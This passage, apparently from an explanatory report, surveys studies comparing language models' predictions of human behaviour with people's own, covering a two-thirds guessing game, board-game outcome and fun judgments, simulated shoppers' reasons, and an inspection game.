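| Students, two-thirds | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

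Eleven of the 20 averages are too low and nine are too high, so the models did not generally overestimate people's reasoning. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time. In 16 of the 20 cases, the model's average guess was closer to the winning number than the average human guess was. However, the models never competed against real people, and their training data may have included accounts of these famous experiments.

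Alekseenko and colleagues also tested an older family of Llama models in five sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Across the four situations in the table, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, missed the winning number by an average of 36. The model with 70 billion missed by 15, and the one with 405 billion by 6. Within this family, larger models therefore predicted people better. The newer Llama 4 Maverick missed by 12, mostly because it guessed too low. This could mean that a model can become too sophisticated for the game, but Maverick also differs from the older models in its design and training.

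None of the five main models explained why guessing 0 can never lose against a single opponent, and against one first-year student their average guesses were all between 19 and 26. This fits the earlier research that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) summarizes, which found that models that reason well don't reliably play games rationally. People may not realise this, since *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people who play against language models expect them to be rational. Anyone who guessed 0 in a large group of models like GPT-4o would probably be reasoning further than the others.

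### Whether abler models think less like people

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with people's on 121 board games, mostly new variations on noughts and crosses. More than 450 people read the rules and judged, before playing, how each game was likely to turn out or how much fun it would be. The models answered the same questions. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result if both sides played perfectly.

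The table shows how much of the variation in those perfect-play results each group's or model's predictions explained.

| Who predicted | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| People | 62% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 31% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 38% |
| o1 | 50% |
| o3 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 82% |

From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models came closer to both the correct results and people's judgements. GPT-5 was closer still to the correct results but further from people's judgements. This looks like the reversal that the argument about predicting others implies.

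However, Collins and colleagues asked the models to judge the games, not to guess what people would say. A person who knows the right answer can still predict that others will get it wrong. More relevantly, the researchers could get o3 to reason more like a perfect player, but found it harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a beginner. This is some evidence that a more capable model can have more difficulty reasoning like ordinary people, although it comes from one model and one kind of game.

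Judging how fun a game is comes closer to predicting taste, because the only correct answer is what people enjoy. Models that reasoned before answering generally matched people better than models that didn't, but the more advanced reasoning models were not consistently better than the less advanced ones. Beyond some point, knowing what people enjoy may matter more than being able to analyse a game.

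Models can also misjudge people by relying too much on the text they are given. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), language models simulated shoppers' reasons for wanting or rejecting a product. They tended to repeat the selling points in the product description, even for shoppers who had rejected those points. The researchers predicted what people would buy more accurately when they used the shoppers' own reasons instead.

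Better instructions can correct some of these mistakes without making the model more capable. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) tested models on an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. Models earned more when the researchers prompted them to reason about the other player, which suggests they already had some ability to predict opponents but weren't using it.
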